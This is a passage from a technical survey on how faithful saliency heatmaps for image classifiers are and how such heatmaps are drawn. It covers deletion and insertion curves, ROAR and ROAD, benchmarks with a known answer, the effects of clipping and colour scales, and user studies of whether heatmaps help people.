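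The four-patch example is small enough to compute a deletion score by hand. The margin map ranks the patches in the order ears, whiskers, fur, collar. The map of the cat logit ranks fur and ears equally, and here we put fur ahead of ears.

| Patches masked | Cat probability, margin map | Cat probability, logit map |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
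| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. Joining the points with straight lines gives the margin map an area of

¼ × (0.881/2 + 0.5 + 0.269 + 0.269 + 0.5/2) = 0.432.

The logit map describes the cat logit exactly, but its area under the deletion curve is 0.585, which makes it look less faithful. It scores worse because the curve tracks the probability, which fur does not affect. A deletion score therefore depends on the output chosen for the curve, and it can be worse for a map that describes a different output.

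### When the mask itself changes the score

The main objection to these tests is that a half-masked photograph is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall simply because the network is unreliable on such images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and most of the original fall came from their unfamiliar appearance.

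The replacement can also act as evidence for a class. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) warns that a replacement colour may resemble sky, water or cloth, which interferes with tests of the classes "aeroplane", "boat" and "person". Random colours avoid this but create sharp edges, which affect classes the network recognises by their edges.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose a different replacement for each of their scores. They insert pixels into a blurred image because, on a plain canvas, the outline of the inserted region can look like an object. They delete pixels by setting them to a constant because a good classifier can often recognize what a small blurred region contained. Both choices are sensible, but the two scores therefore differ in how pixels are hidden as well as in whether they are added or removed.

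*Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of explanation methods on deletion and insertion depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. *Learn to Rank* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by averaging its scores over black, mean-colour and blurred replacements. Averaging makes the scores depend less on one arbitrary choice, but it can hide cases where two methods swap ranks under different replacements.

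*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) uses a more direct check, comparing the network's hidden activations for the altered image with those for the original. If the class score is still high but the activations are very different, the network may be reaching the same answer in a different way, so the score provides little evidence about the original decision.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the damaged images familiar. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), has four steps:

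1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means that the heatmaps found more of the useful information.

They first tested it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and deliberately ranked the 12 useless features as most important. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features in that order, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

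On photographs, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation surprisingly all did worse than a random ranking, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. They were also no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the image, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared maps, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

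Integrated gradients also did poorly in later tests on the small CIFAR-10 images. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), when integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP chose which pixels to remove, accuracy did not drop until 70% of them had been removed. Grad-CAM was among the best methods. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Grad-CAM did much better than integrated gradients, and points out that integrated gradients does poorly at finding the pixels that matter even though it satisfies completeness.

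### The objection to retraining

ROAR never runs the original network on the altered images. *GANMEX* (2020) objects that ROAR measures how well a method finds the dataset's key features, because the accuracy comes from a series of new models.

ROAR can give a faithful heatmap a bad score. Suppose that a classifier relies entirely on the copyright tag in the horse photographs, and a heatmap marks only the tag. ROAR removes the tag from every photograph and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the horse instead, so accuracy stays high and the heatmap scores badly. A heatmap of the horse, which the original classifier never used, would score no better, because the new network could still learn from the tag.

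Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one that produced the heatmaps. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They also accept that accuracy may not drop until every copy of a repeated piece of information is removed, and recommend testing several levels of removal to detect this. But a sudden drop at 70% removal would show only that the data contain repeated information, not which copy the original network used.

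### Masks that give away the class

Another problem with retraining is that the new network can learn from the shape of the mask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so ROAR blanks out the left side of some images and the right side of others. The new network can infer the answer from the position of the blank area, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a poor score.

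They write the information about class C that remains in the altered image x′, when M is the mask, as

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which the test is supposed to measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The third cancels the second if nobody can tell from the altered image which pixels the test replaced. With a constant fill colour, the mask is visible, so the third term is close to zero and the information in the mask's shape still affects the result.

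The masks alone leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks without any pixel values. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for full images. This also strengthens the doubt about the retrained networks in the overinterpretation study, because they learned from pixels that another network had chosen.

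Their own test, ROAD (remove and debias), hides the mask with a better in-fill. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the pixel becomes 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where several adjacent pixels are missing, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the in-fill by its smoothness.

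To see whether the in-fill helped, Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods under different versions of the test and calculated the rank correlation between the results:

| Versions compared | Constant fill | ROAD's in-fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most or least important pixels first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most or least important pixels first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
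| With or without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With or without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant value, reversing the order of removal gave an unrelated ranking of the explanation methods. The rankings agreed fairly well with the new in-fill, and retraining made little difference. ROAD therefore skips retraining and runs the original network, which also avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different model. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

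The in-fill also reversed one of ROAR's main findings. Among four versions of integrated gradients, the one with ordinary SmoothGrad ranked first in both orders of removal, and those with SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad ranked last. This ranking comes from CIFAR-10, which Hooker and colleagues did not use, but Rong and colleagues report that their results on Food-101, which both studies used, support their findings. ROAR's results may therefore depend heavily on the shapes of the masks.

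Agreement between versions of a test does not show that the test is right. The eight methods were also all variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the correlations don't show how ROAD ranks Grad-CAM or RISE. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD have a persistent blurriness bias. The 2021 study of CIFAR-10 found a sign of this bias when smoothing alone brought the ROAR score of its own method's maps level with Grad-CAM's. The bias probably arises because neighbouring pixels are similar. If every second pixel is removed, as with a noisy map, the remaining pixels still show what was there, but removing a whole block, as with a smooth map, also removes its contents.

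### Generative in-filling

A generative model can fill the gap left by a missing object with a plausible background, which a weighted average can't do. It generates the new contents from the rest of the photograph, so the altered image should look like an ordinary photograph and the original network can classify it without retraining. Yi and colleagues used a network of this kind to make their maps. Rong and colleagues also tried generative in-filling, but preferred their simpler method for ROAD because it is fast and needs no training.

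A more realistic in-fill is not always a better test. Given a cat's face without ears, a generative model will probably fill in ears. If it does so 80% of the time in the four-patch example, the average cat probability after "removing" the ears would be 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.805. This is still above a threshold of 0.7, although the decision about this image depends on the ears. The opposite error is also possible, because the model could fill the gap with an object from another class. A generative in-fill therefore measures how much a region adds to the information in the rest of the image. Finding out how the network used the original pixels requires a different test.

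### Images with a known answer

Another approach is to build images or networks for which the right answer is known in advance. In the simplest such test, Böhle and colleagues arranged nine photographs in a grid and showed it to B-cos networks. They scored each map by the share of its positive values that fell in the cell containing the target class. A uniform map would score 11%. Integrated gradients scored higher than that, but far lower than the B-cos maps.

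The grid test assumes that the evidence for a class lies only in its own cell, which may be false. Suppose a grid contains the cat from the four-patch example and a dog with fur and a collar, and the network adds up the evidence from both cells. The cat adds 5 to the cat logit, and the dog's fur adds 2. A correct map of the cat logit therefore puts 5/7 of its values, or 71%, in the cat's cell. The margin map scores 100%, because the fur's contributions to the two logits cancel and the collar's value is negative. A correct map can therefore score below 100% because the network uses evidence from other cells or because the map explains the logit rather than the margin, and the test favours contrastive maps.

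Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, removed this uncertainty with a variant called DiFull, which processes each cell separately and connects each class output to only one cell. Pixels in other cells cannot influence that output, so any value a map gives them is an error.

Much of the result follows from the formulas of the main methods. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion give zero to every disconnected pixel, because changing it doesn't affect the score. HiResCAM and LayerCAM do the same, since they use the gradient at each position. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, so it can mark a feature in a disconnected cell, as it did in the two-channel example. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same fault in Grad-CAM when they disconnected the bottom of the image instead of whole cells. RISE gives each disconnected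 pixel roughly the average score over all masks, as it gave 0.75 to the background in the example with two eyes.

Passing DiFull shows only that a method does not highlight pixels that cannot affect the class score. It does not show whether the method ranks the other pixels correctly, so a noisy gradient map passes as easily as a good explanation.

FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, tests the explanation's ranking of importance directly. It uses computer-generated cartoon birds whose classes differ in parts such as the beak, wings and tail. The software can redraw a bird without one of its parts, which avoids leaving a grey patch in the image. The fall in the class score shows how much the network relied on that part, and the researchers compare this with the importance the explanation gives it. They scored 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods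 on several properties and found that their strengths and weaknesses varied, with no single ranking across all properties.

The known answer still comes from removing one part at a time, which misses redundant evidence, as occlusion did with the two eyes. A map that correctly marks two interchangeable parts will therefore not match the known answer. The networks are also trained on cartoons, so a method that explains them well may do worse on photographs.

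### How the methods compare now

Chockler and colleagues published one of the broadest recent comparisons in June 2026, with up to nine tools on three networks and four datasets. They divided each curve by the network's confidence in the full image, so an insertion score can exceed 1 if some pixels count against the class. They also measured how much of the image, taken in the order of each map, was enough to produce the original label. For ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the results were:

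| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of image needed for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 1.110 | 0.340 | 3.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.006 | 0.407 | 4.9% |
| LIME | 0.987 | 0.331 | 6.5% |
| RISE | 0.890 | 0.373 | 10.3% |
| NoiseTunnel (integrated gradients with added noise) | 0.761 | 0.127 | 18.5% |
| GradientSHAP (gradient-based Shapley estimate) | 0.647 | 0.098 | 28.6% |
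| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.597 | 0.357 | 27.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.177 | 40.6% |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley estimate from masked copies) | 0.255 | 0.265 | 66.9% |

Insertion and deletion scores rank the methods differently. Grad-CAM is second on insertion but last on deletion, while GradientSHAP is sixth on insertion and first on deletion. Across all nine methods, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.48. It is −0.38 for ConvNeXt and 0.26 for a vision transformer, each with eight methods. These correlations are rough because they cover so few methods, but they don't support the common practice of treating insertion and deletion as measures of the same quality.

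The results also depend on the network. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM fell from second place to last on insertion and needed 63% of the image to produce the label.

Chockler and colleagues argue that deletion is a poor measure because a low score requires the image to contain only one explanation. In their example, a photograph of a starfish has four separate regions, each enough for the classifier to give that label. ReX's map scores well on insertion, at 0.97, but its deletion score is 0.32 because the classifier keeps the label until all four regions have been damaged. But this redundancy raises the deletion curve for every method, so it can't by itself explain why one method does worse than another on the same photographs.

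A better explanation is that insertion favours pixels that are sufficient for the decision, while deletion favours pixels that are necessary for it. Suppose that a network accepts a class if patches A and B are both visible, or if C and D are both visible. No ranking of these four patches is best on both scores. The order A, B, C, D is best for insertion because the first two patches are enough for the network to accept the class, but it takes three deletions to reverse the decision. The order A, C, B, D is best for deletion because removing one patch from each pair reverses the decision in two steps, but it takes three insertions before the network accepts the class.

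A clear limitation of the comparison is that ReX is the researchers' own tool and searches for exactly the small sufficient sets that the last column measures. Other papers in this literature also report strong results for their own methods. RISE had better deletion and insertion scores than LIME and Grad-CAM in the paper that introduced RISE and both metrics, but in 2026 LIME beat it on both with the same network design. *Learn to Rank* reports that its own method does particularly well on deletion.

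Putting the tests side by side shows how little they agree about three of the best-known methods:

| Method | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, ResNet-50 | ROAR | Pixels that cannot affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 8th of 9 | 3rd of 9 | Worse than random on ImageNet | Gives them zero |
| Grad-CAM | 2nd of 9 | 9th of 9 | Among the best on CIFAR-10 | Can mark them |
| RISE | 4th of 9 | 8th of 9 | Not in these studies | Gives them positive values |

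Researchers have not settled on one test. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) uses insertion as its main measure for correctly classified images and treats deletion as secondary. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking the faithfulness of RISE maps with either ROAR or both insertion and deletion. These tests can rank explanation methods differently, so a laboratory following this advice should choose its test before seeing the results.

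### An impossibility theorem

The poor agreement might seem to call for a method with better mathematical guarantees. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two popular guarantees do not help with some basic questions. They assume that:

- the attributions are complete, so they add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline, or its average output over many baselines;
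- they are linear, so the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the separate attributions;
- the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the image places little restriction on its behaviour elsewhere.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet the first two conditions, and neural networks easily meet the third.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the score. By the theorem, no rule for reading the attribution does better than guessing in the worst case. More exactly, the rate at which the rule correctly answers "yes" and the rate at which it correctly answers "no" add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

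An example with one input, x, shows why. The baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 2. One model outputs x/2 everywhere, and another outputs x up to x = 1.5 and 3 − x after that. Both outputs rise from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both models. Yet a small increase in the actual input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's, so nobody can tell from the attribution which effect the increase will have. Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to build similar cases with many inputs.

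The theorem shows what can happen, not how often it does, so it leaves open whether trained image classifiers behave like the awkward models in the proof. It doesn't apply to restricted models such as linear classifiers, where the attribution and the distance from the baseline together determine the slope. It also doesn't cover methods that are not complete, such as the plain gradient, which answers this particular question correctly by definition. The theorem also doesn't show that the attributions are wrong about the total change from the baseline, which they divide among the pixels.

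Completeness is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent, including how closely the sum of the attributions matches the change in the output. It notes that complete methods pass this test trivially. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, a user can test whether the ears were needed for the decision by masking them and comparing the new score with τ.

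### Counting pixels until the decision changes

Deletion, insertion and AOPC average a score, usually a probability, over a curve. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 therefore counts as much as a fall from 0.75 to 0.55, but only the second reverses the decision at a threshold of τ = 0.7.

Grabska-Barwińska scores the decision instead. She removes pixels until the network's top class changes, and records how much of the image's signal she has removed by then:

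e = 1 − ‖xₛ‖ / ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and xₛ is the image at the point where the label changes. She prefers to begin with the least important pixels, so a good map allows her to remove a lot before the label changes.

She also repeats the removal with a heatmap that the same method made for a different image, and subtracts the result. This control has the same texture and range of values as the real map, so it disrupts the network in much the same way. Any remaining advantage must come from the match between the map and the image. A random ranking, the control in many other tests, scatters the removed pixels and disrupts the network differently.

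Her test uses the top class, but it adapts easily to a decision threshold. For an image that the user accepts, remove the pixels from most to least important and record the smallest number k for which the score is below τ. A low k means that the map quickly found pixels the decision needed. Consider two maps of the same image, with the following class probabilities:

| Pixels removed | Map 1 | Map 2 |
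|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Map 1 has the better deletion score, 0.574 against 0.640. At τ = 0.85, the decision reverses after deleting 20% of the pixels with Map 1 and 40% with Map 2. At τ = 0.7, it takes 80% with Map 1 but still 40% with Map 2, so the better map depends on the threshold.

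One deletion curve gives k for every threshold, so the test takes no more computation than the usual one. If the fully masked image still scores above τ, the decision may never change, and leaving such images out of the average would make the method look better than it is. The score can also rise above τ again, as the cat probability rose when the collar disappeared, so anyone reporting k should state whether it refers to the first crossing. For rejected images, the test has to remove evidence against the class and count the pixels removed until the score reaches τ.

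The same count works for insertion, where it gives the number of top-ranked pixels that are enough for acceptance. The last column of the 2026 comparison is this kind of count, but uses the original label instead of a threshold. *Learn to Rank* also comes close to a decision score, since it tracks how many images the network still classifies correctly as pixels are removed. Counting the images that score at least τ, instead of those classified correctly, would show how well each method explains decisions at that threshold.

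## How heatmaps are drawn and what viewers infer

Removal tests use the numbers in an attribution map, but people see a coloured picture of them. To draw that picture, software combines colour channels, rescales the values, often drops their signs, enlarges the grid and blends the result with the photograph. The picture can therefore mislead even when the numbers are accurate. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) treats drawing as a source of error separate from faults in the network or the attribution method.

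### From raw values to brightness

Methods that work on pixels usually give each pixel three values, one per colour channel, and the software has to combine them into one. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compare four ways to do this. If a pixel's channels contribute 3, −2 and −1 to the class score, the mean is 0, which correctly shows that the pixel had no net effect. The other three rules make the pixel look important, because the maximum and the largest absolute value are both 3 and the root mean square is 2.2.

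In the four-patch example, the margin map for cat over dog is F = 0, E = 2, W = 1, C = −1. Suppose a second photograph shows the same cat in fog, so every patch contributes a tenth as much. The foggy photograph has a margin of 0.2 and a cat probability of 0.55, so a user with τ = 0.7 accepts the clear photograph and rejects the foggy one.

| Patch | Clear photo | Foggy photo | Either map, divided by its own maximum | The same, without signs | Without signs, clipped at 0.5 and rescaled |
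|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ears | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whiskers | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Collar | −1 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing each map by its own maximum makes the heatmaps for the two photographs identical. Dropping the plus and minus signs makes the collar seem to support "cat" as the whiskers do, although it counted against it. After high values are clipped, the ears, whiskers and collar all appear at full brightness.

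Tětková and colleagues avoid the first problem by dividing every map in a set by the same number, the 99th percentile of all the values in the set, so that a few extreme pixels do not determine the scale. On the clear photograph's scale, the foggy map would peak at 0.1.

Heatmaps still commonly omit the signs of the values they show. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains a network that diagnoses depression from video, displays absolute values scaled from 0 to 1, with 2% of outliers beyond the range. The scale covers the whole clip, so viewers can compare frames, but they can't tell from the heatmap whether a highlighted smile counted for or against depression.

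Another common formula subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) applies it to the values from several methods before comparing them. In the clear photograph, this formula gives the ears 1, the whiskers 0.67, the fur 0.33 and the collar 0. The fur, which made no difference to the margin, looks like moderate evidence for the cat, and the collar, which was evidence against the cat, looks irrelevant.

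### What clipping reveals and hides

Clipping is meant to stop a few pixels with very high attribution from making the rest too dim to see. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues took a photograph that a network labelled "fireboat" and set each pixel's brightness in proportion to its attribution. The picture showed some water jets on the left but not the jets on the right or the boat. It looked much like a picture of the top 500 pixels alone, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images, about 150,000 of roughly a million pixels had to be visible to show 80% of the attribution.

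Pixels with substantial attribution can look black in a heatmap because the values span a wide range. In the fireboat map, the brightest pixel had about 25 times the attribution of the weakest pixel needed to cover 75% of the total. On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the weaker pixel gets a level of about 10, which looks black. Clipping the map at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the weaker pixel to a visible level of about 50, but it also made the top 1% of pixels all look equally important.

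For a retinal photograph with severe diabetic eye disease, the unclipped map did not highlight many of the small haemorrhages that doctors use for diagnosis. Two ophthalmologists preferred a version clipped at the 30th and 95th percentiles. Their preference supports clipping as a way to make faint evidence visible, but viewers of the clipped map can't tell how faint that evidence was.

### Smoothing, enlargement and colour

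Some tools also clean up the heatmap. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues describe two standard operations, filling small holes and removing small isolated specks. They warn that a network may rely on a texture that looks like noise, in which case the cleanup removes evidence of that reliance. They suggest giving users separate control over the cleanup.

Enlarging a coarse heatmap changes how large the evidence appears. Suppose a 7 by 7 map has a value of 1 in its central cell and 0 everywhere else. That cell corresponds to 1,024 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, but linear interpolation spreads its value over 4,096 pixels, fading towards the edges. A heatmap cut-off of 0.2 highlights about 1,960 of those pixels, and a cut-off of 0.5 highlights about 630. In both cases, the software generates the smooth outline from a single number, even though it looks precise to the pixel.

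A rainbow colour scale adds edges that are not in the data. A typical scale runs from blue at 0 through cyan, green and yellow to red at 1. On a standard screen, pure yellow is more than four times as bright as pure red, so the picture gets darker as the values rise from 0.75 to 1. A smooth peak in the array therefore looks like a dark red core inside a bright yellow ring.

People readily treat the colour bands in a heatmap as objects with borders. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning* (Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim, 2022), a participant criticised one heatmap of a French horn because its "red area is too small to capture the body of the horn". The red area was only the part of the map near the top of the colour scale, so a different scale would have changed its size without changing the explanation.

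### What the photograph adds

Many displays blend the heatmap with the photograph. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2017) uses attributions as a "(soft) window" over the image, so that pixels with higher attributions show more of the photograph. If the software multiplies brightness by attribution, a pale pixel with a brightness of 200 and an attribution of 0.3 appears at 60. A more important dark pixel, with a brightness of 20 and the maximum attribution of 1, stays at 20, so it appears a third as bright as the pale one.

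The photograph also supplies detail that the heatmap lacks. A blurred patch over a cat's head looks like an explanation based on ears and whiskers because the viewer can see them through it. *SketchXplain* (2026), which had people recognise facial expressions from different visualisations, notes that a photograph masked by a heatmap is easier to use than the heatmap alone, but "unfairly leaks photo input data". Adebayo and colleagues warn that judging heatmaps by eye can be misleading, and the detail visible in the photograph is one reason.

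Placing the photograph and the map side by side keeps the photograph from showing through the map, but makes it harder to match locations. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for weather models, offers contour lines as an alternative to filled colour, so that the explanation does not interfere with the colours of the layer below. Contours leave the picture visible, but someone has to choose the value at which each line is drawn.

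### How the cut-off changes a comparison

Researchers usually compare a heatmap with an expert-outlined region by turning the heatmap into a mask of the pixels whose values are above a heatmap cut-off. They then calculate the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the region divided by the number in either. Which of two heatmaps gets the higher IoU can depend on the cut-off.

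Suppose the expert's region contains 20 pixels. In Map A, 10 of them have a value of 1, and the other 10 have a value of 0.4, as do five pixels outside the region. In Map B, 16 pixels inside the region and four outside it have a value of 1. All other pixels in both maps have a value of 0.

| Cut-off | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20/25 = 0.80 | 16/24 = 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 16/24 = 0.67 |

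Map A is better at 0.3 and Map B is better at 0.5.

Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured this effect on photographs of skin lesions. The dataset, HAM10000, has 10,015 images, but the comparison of heatmaps used only 500 from the test set, including all 167 of its melanomas. Aksoy compared seven methods with outlines of the lesions at 19 cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95. The paper writes the cut-off as τ, although it has nothing to do with accepting a class. The results for five of the methods were:

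| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the IoU curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI (integrated gradients added up over regions) | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

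LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a cut-off of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its own score never changes. Aksoy attributes the constant score to LIME's use of image segments, but XRAI also uses regions and its score falls by almost half. A more likely reason is that the LIME maps contained only two values, so every cut-off selected the same pixels.

The paper also claims that the cut-off can alter rankings by more than 200 percentage points. This overstates the result, because that number describes how far one method's score at a single cut-off lies from the area under its own curve. For integrated gradients, the area is 33% below the score at a cut-off of 0.3 and 203% above the score at 0.7, a difference of 236 percentage points, but the method ranks last at all three cut-offs.

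Aksoy proposes the area under the curve as a threshold-free measure, which improves the comparison by making it less dependent on one arbitrary cut-off. The curve covers a range of only 0.9, so the area must be divided by 0.9 to give an average IoU. The paper omits this division, which is why LIME's area appears to be 10% below its constant score. The omission does not affect the ranking.

The measure still depends on how the software scales the map. Map A's average score over cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.95 is 0.62, and Map B's is 0.67. If a developer takes the square root of every value, a common way to brighten faint areas, Map A's 0.4 becomes 0.63 and its average rises to 0.69. Map B's values stay at 0 and 1, so Map A now scores higher, even though the ranking of pixels by value within each map has not changed.

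In the plant-disease paper, the scaled values from Grad-CAM cluster near zero, while those from two versions of relevance propagation cluster around 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore keep few pixels from Grad-CAM and about half of those from relevance propagation. Keeping the same share of pixels from each map, such as the top 5%, avoids this problem because it depends only on how the pixels rank.

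### Comparisons with expert markings

Experts' markings, like object outlines, may not match what the network relied on. The network in Aksoy's study was 91.75% accurate, but labelling every test image "not melanoma" would have been 88.9% accurate. The network recognised only 60% of the melanomas. For a melanoma it missed, a faithful heatmap might mark something other than the lesion.

Lesion size also affects the score. The largest lesions covered at least 14% of the image, so a map that marked the whole image would have had an IoU of at least 0.14 on them. Averaged over the cut-offs, three of the seven methods scored below 0.14 on these lesions. Grad-CAM ranked sixth on small lesions and third on large ones, so a comparison of methods can depend on which patients it includes.

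Radiologists' markings raise the same difficulties. Aksoy cites a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays by Saporta and colleagues as evidence that heatmaps have limitations in medical imaging, and a 2024 study of mammograms in which the best methods highlighted the relevant regions with only 41% accuracy. Low agreement with the markings is a good reason for a doctor not to use a heatmap to locate disease, but it can't show whether the heatmap misrepresented the network or the network relied on the wrong region.

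Sometimes it is unclear even to an expert which region to outline. Tětková and colleagues asked what an outline should contain in photographs of barley grains. A grain with a fungal infection may look pink all over. For a grain that has lost part of its husk, the evidence could be the bare area, its border, or the contrast with the intact part. They used markings from one annotator, and only for grains where the answer seemed obvious.

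### Do heatmaps help people spot mistakes?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph and a heatmap for the network's prediction, but not the name of the predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The photographs showed either birds of many species or ordinary ImageNet objects.

| Heatmap and photographs | Correct predictions that people believed | Wrong predictions that people believed |
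|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, in which an explanation makes people inclined to accept the prediction. But the study had no group without heatmaps, so participants may have trusted the network just as much without them. The results do show that the heatmaps gave people little help in telling right predictions from wrong ones.

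In a harder task, people saw maps for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. For bird photographs that the network had classified correctly, they succeeded 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM and 45.6% with BagNet. When the network was wrong, which is when a user most needs to overrule it, their success rates fell to 26.4% and 32.0%.

Participants also had to say which of the four classes the network had chosen. With BagNet, the chosen class is the one with the reddest map, but participants identified it only 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Small differences between logits are hard to see but can decide the label. If two classes have logits of 20 and 18, one map is only about 11% stronger than the other, but their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 if the other classes have negligible probability.

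In an earlier test, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used heatmaps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. The researchers knew the approximate answer from how they had trained the network. Participants were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

### Do heatmaps help people predict the network?

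If heatmaps explain a classifier, studying a few should help people predict its output. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that maps from relevance propagation helped people notice some image features that affected a network, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. Structured attention graphs did much better in a test by Shitole and colleagues, who developed them, though that test gave people scores for similar images.

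People can be worse at predicting a classifier's output after seeing bad heatmaps than after seeing none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which 1,150 people saw five examples of a classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for seven new images. Some studied the examples with heatmaps and some without, while a control group saw maps, unrelated to the classifier, of whatever stood out visually in each image. The control group did worse than people who had no maps. The failures in the randomisation tests are therefore a practical concern, because a map that merely redraws the image could mislead people in the same way.

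*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest controlled experiment. The researchers used line graphs instead of photographs because people can often guess a photograph's label by recognising the object. Each graph's class was determined by a peak or valley hidden among random rises and falls of similar size. A heatmap marked this peak or valley, and the researchers shifted the marking so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct location. The 200 participants had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then made 20 predictions without it.

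| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

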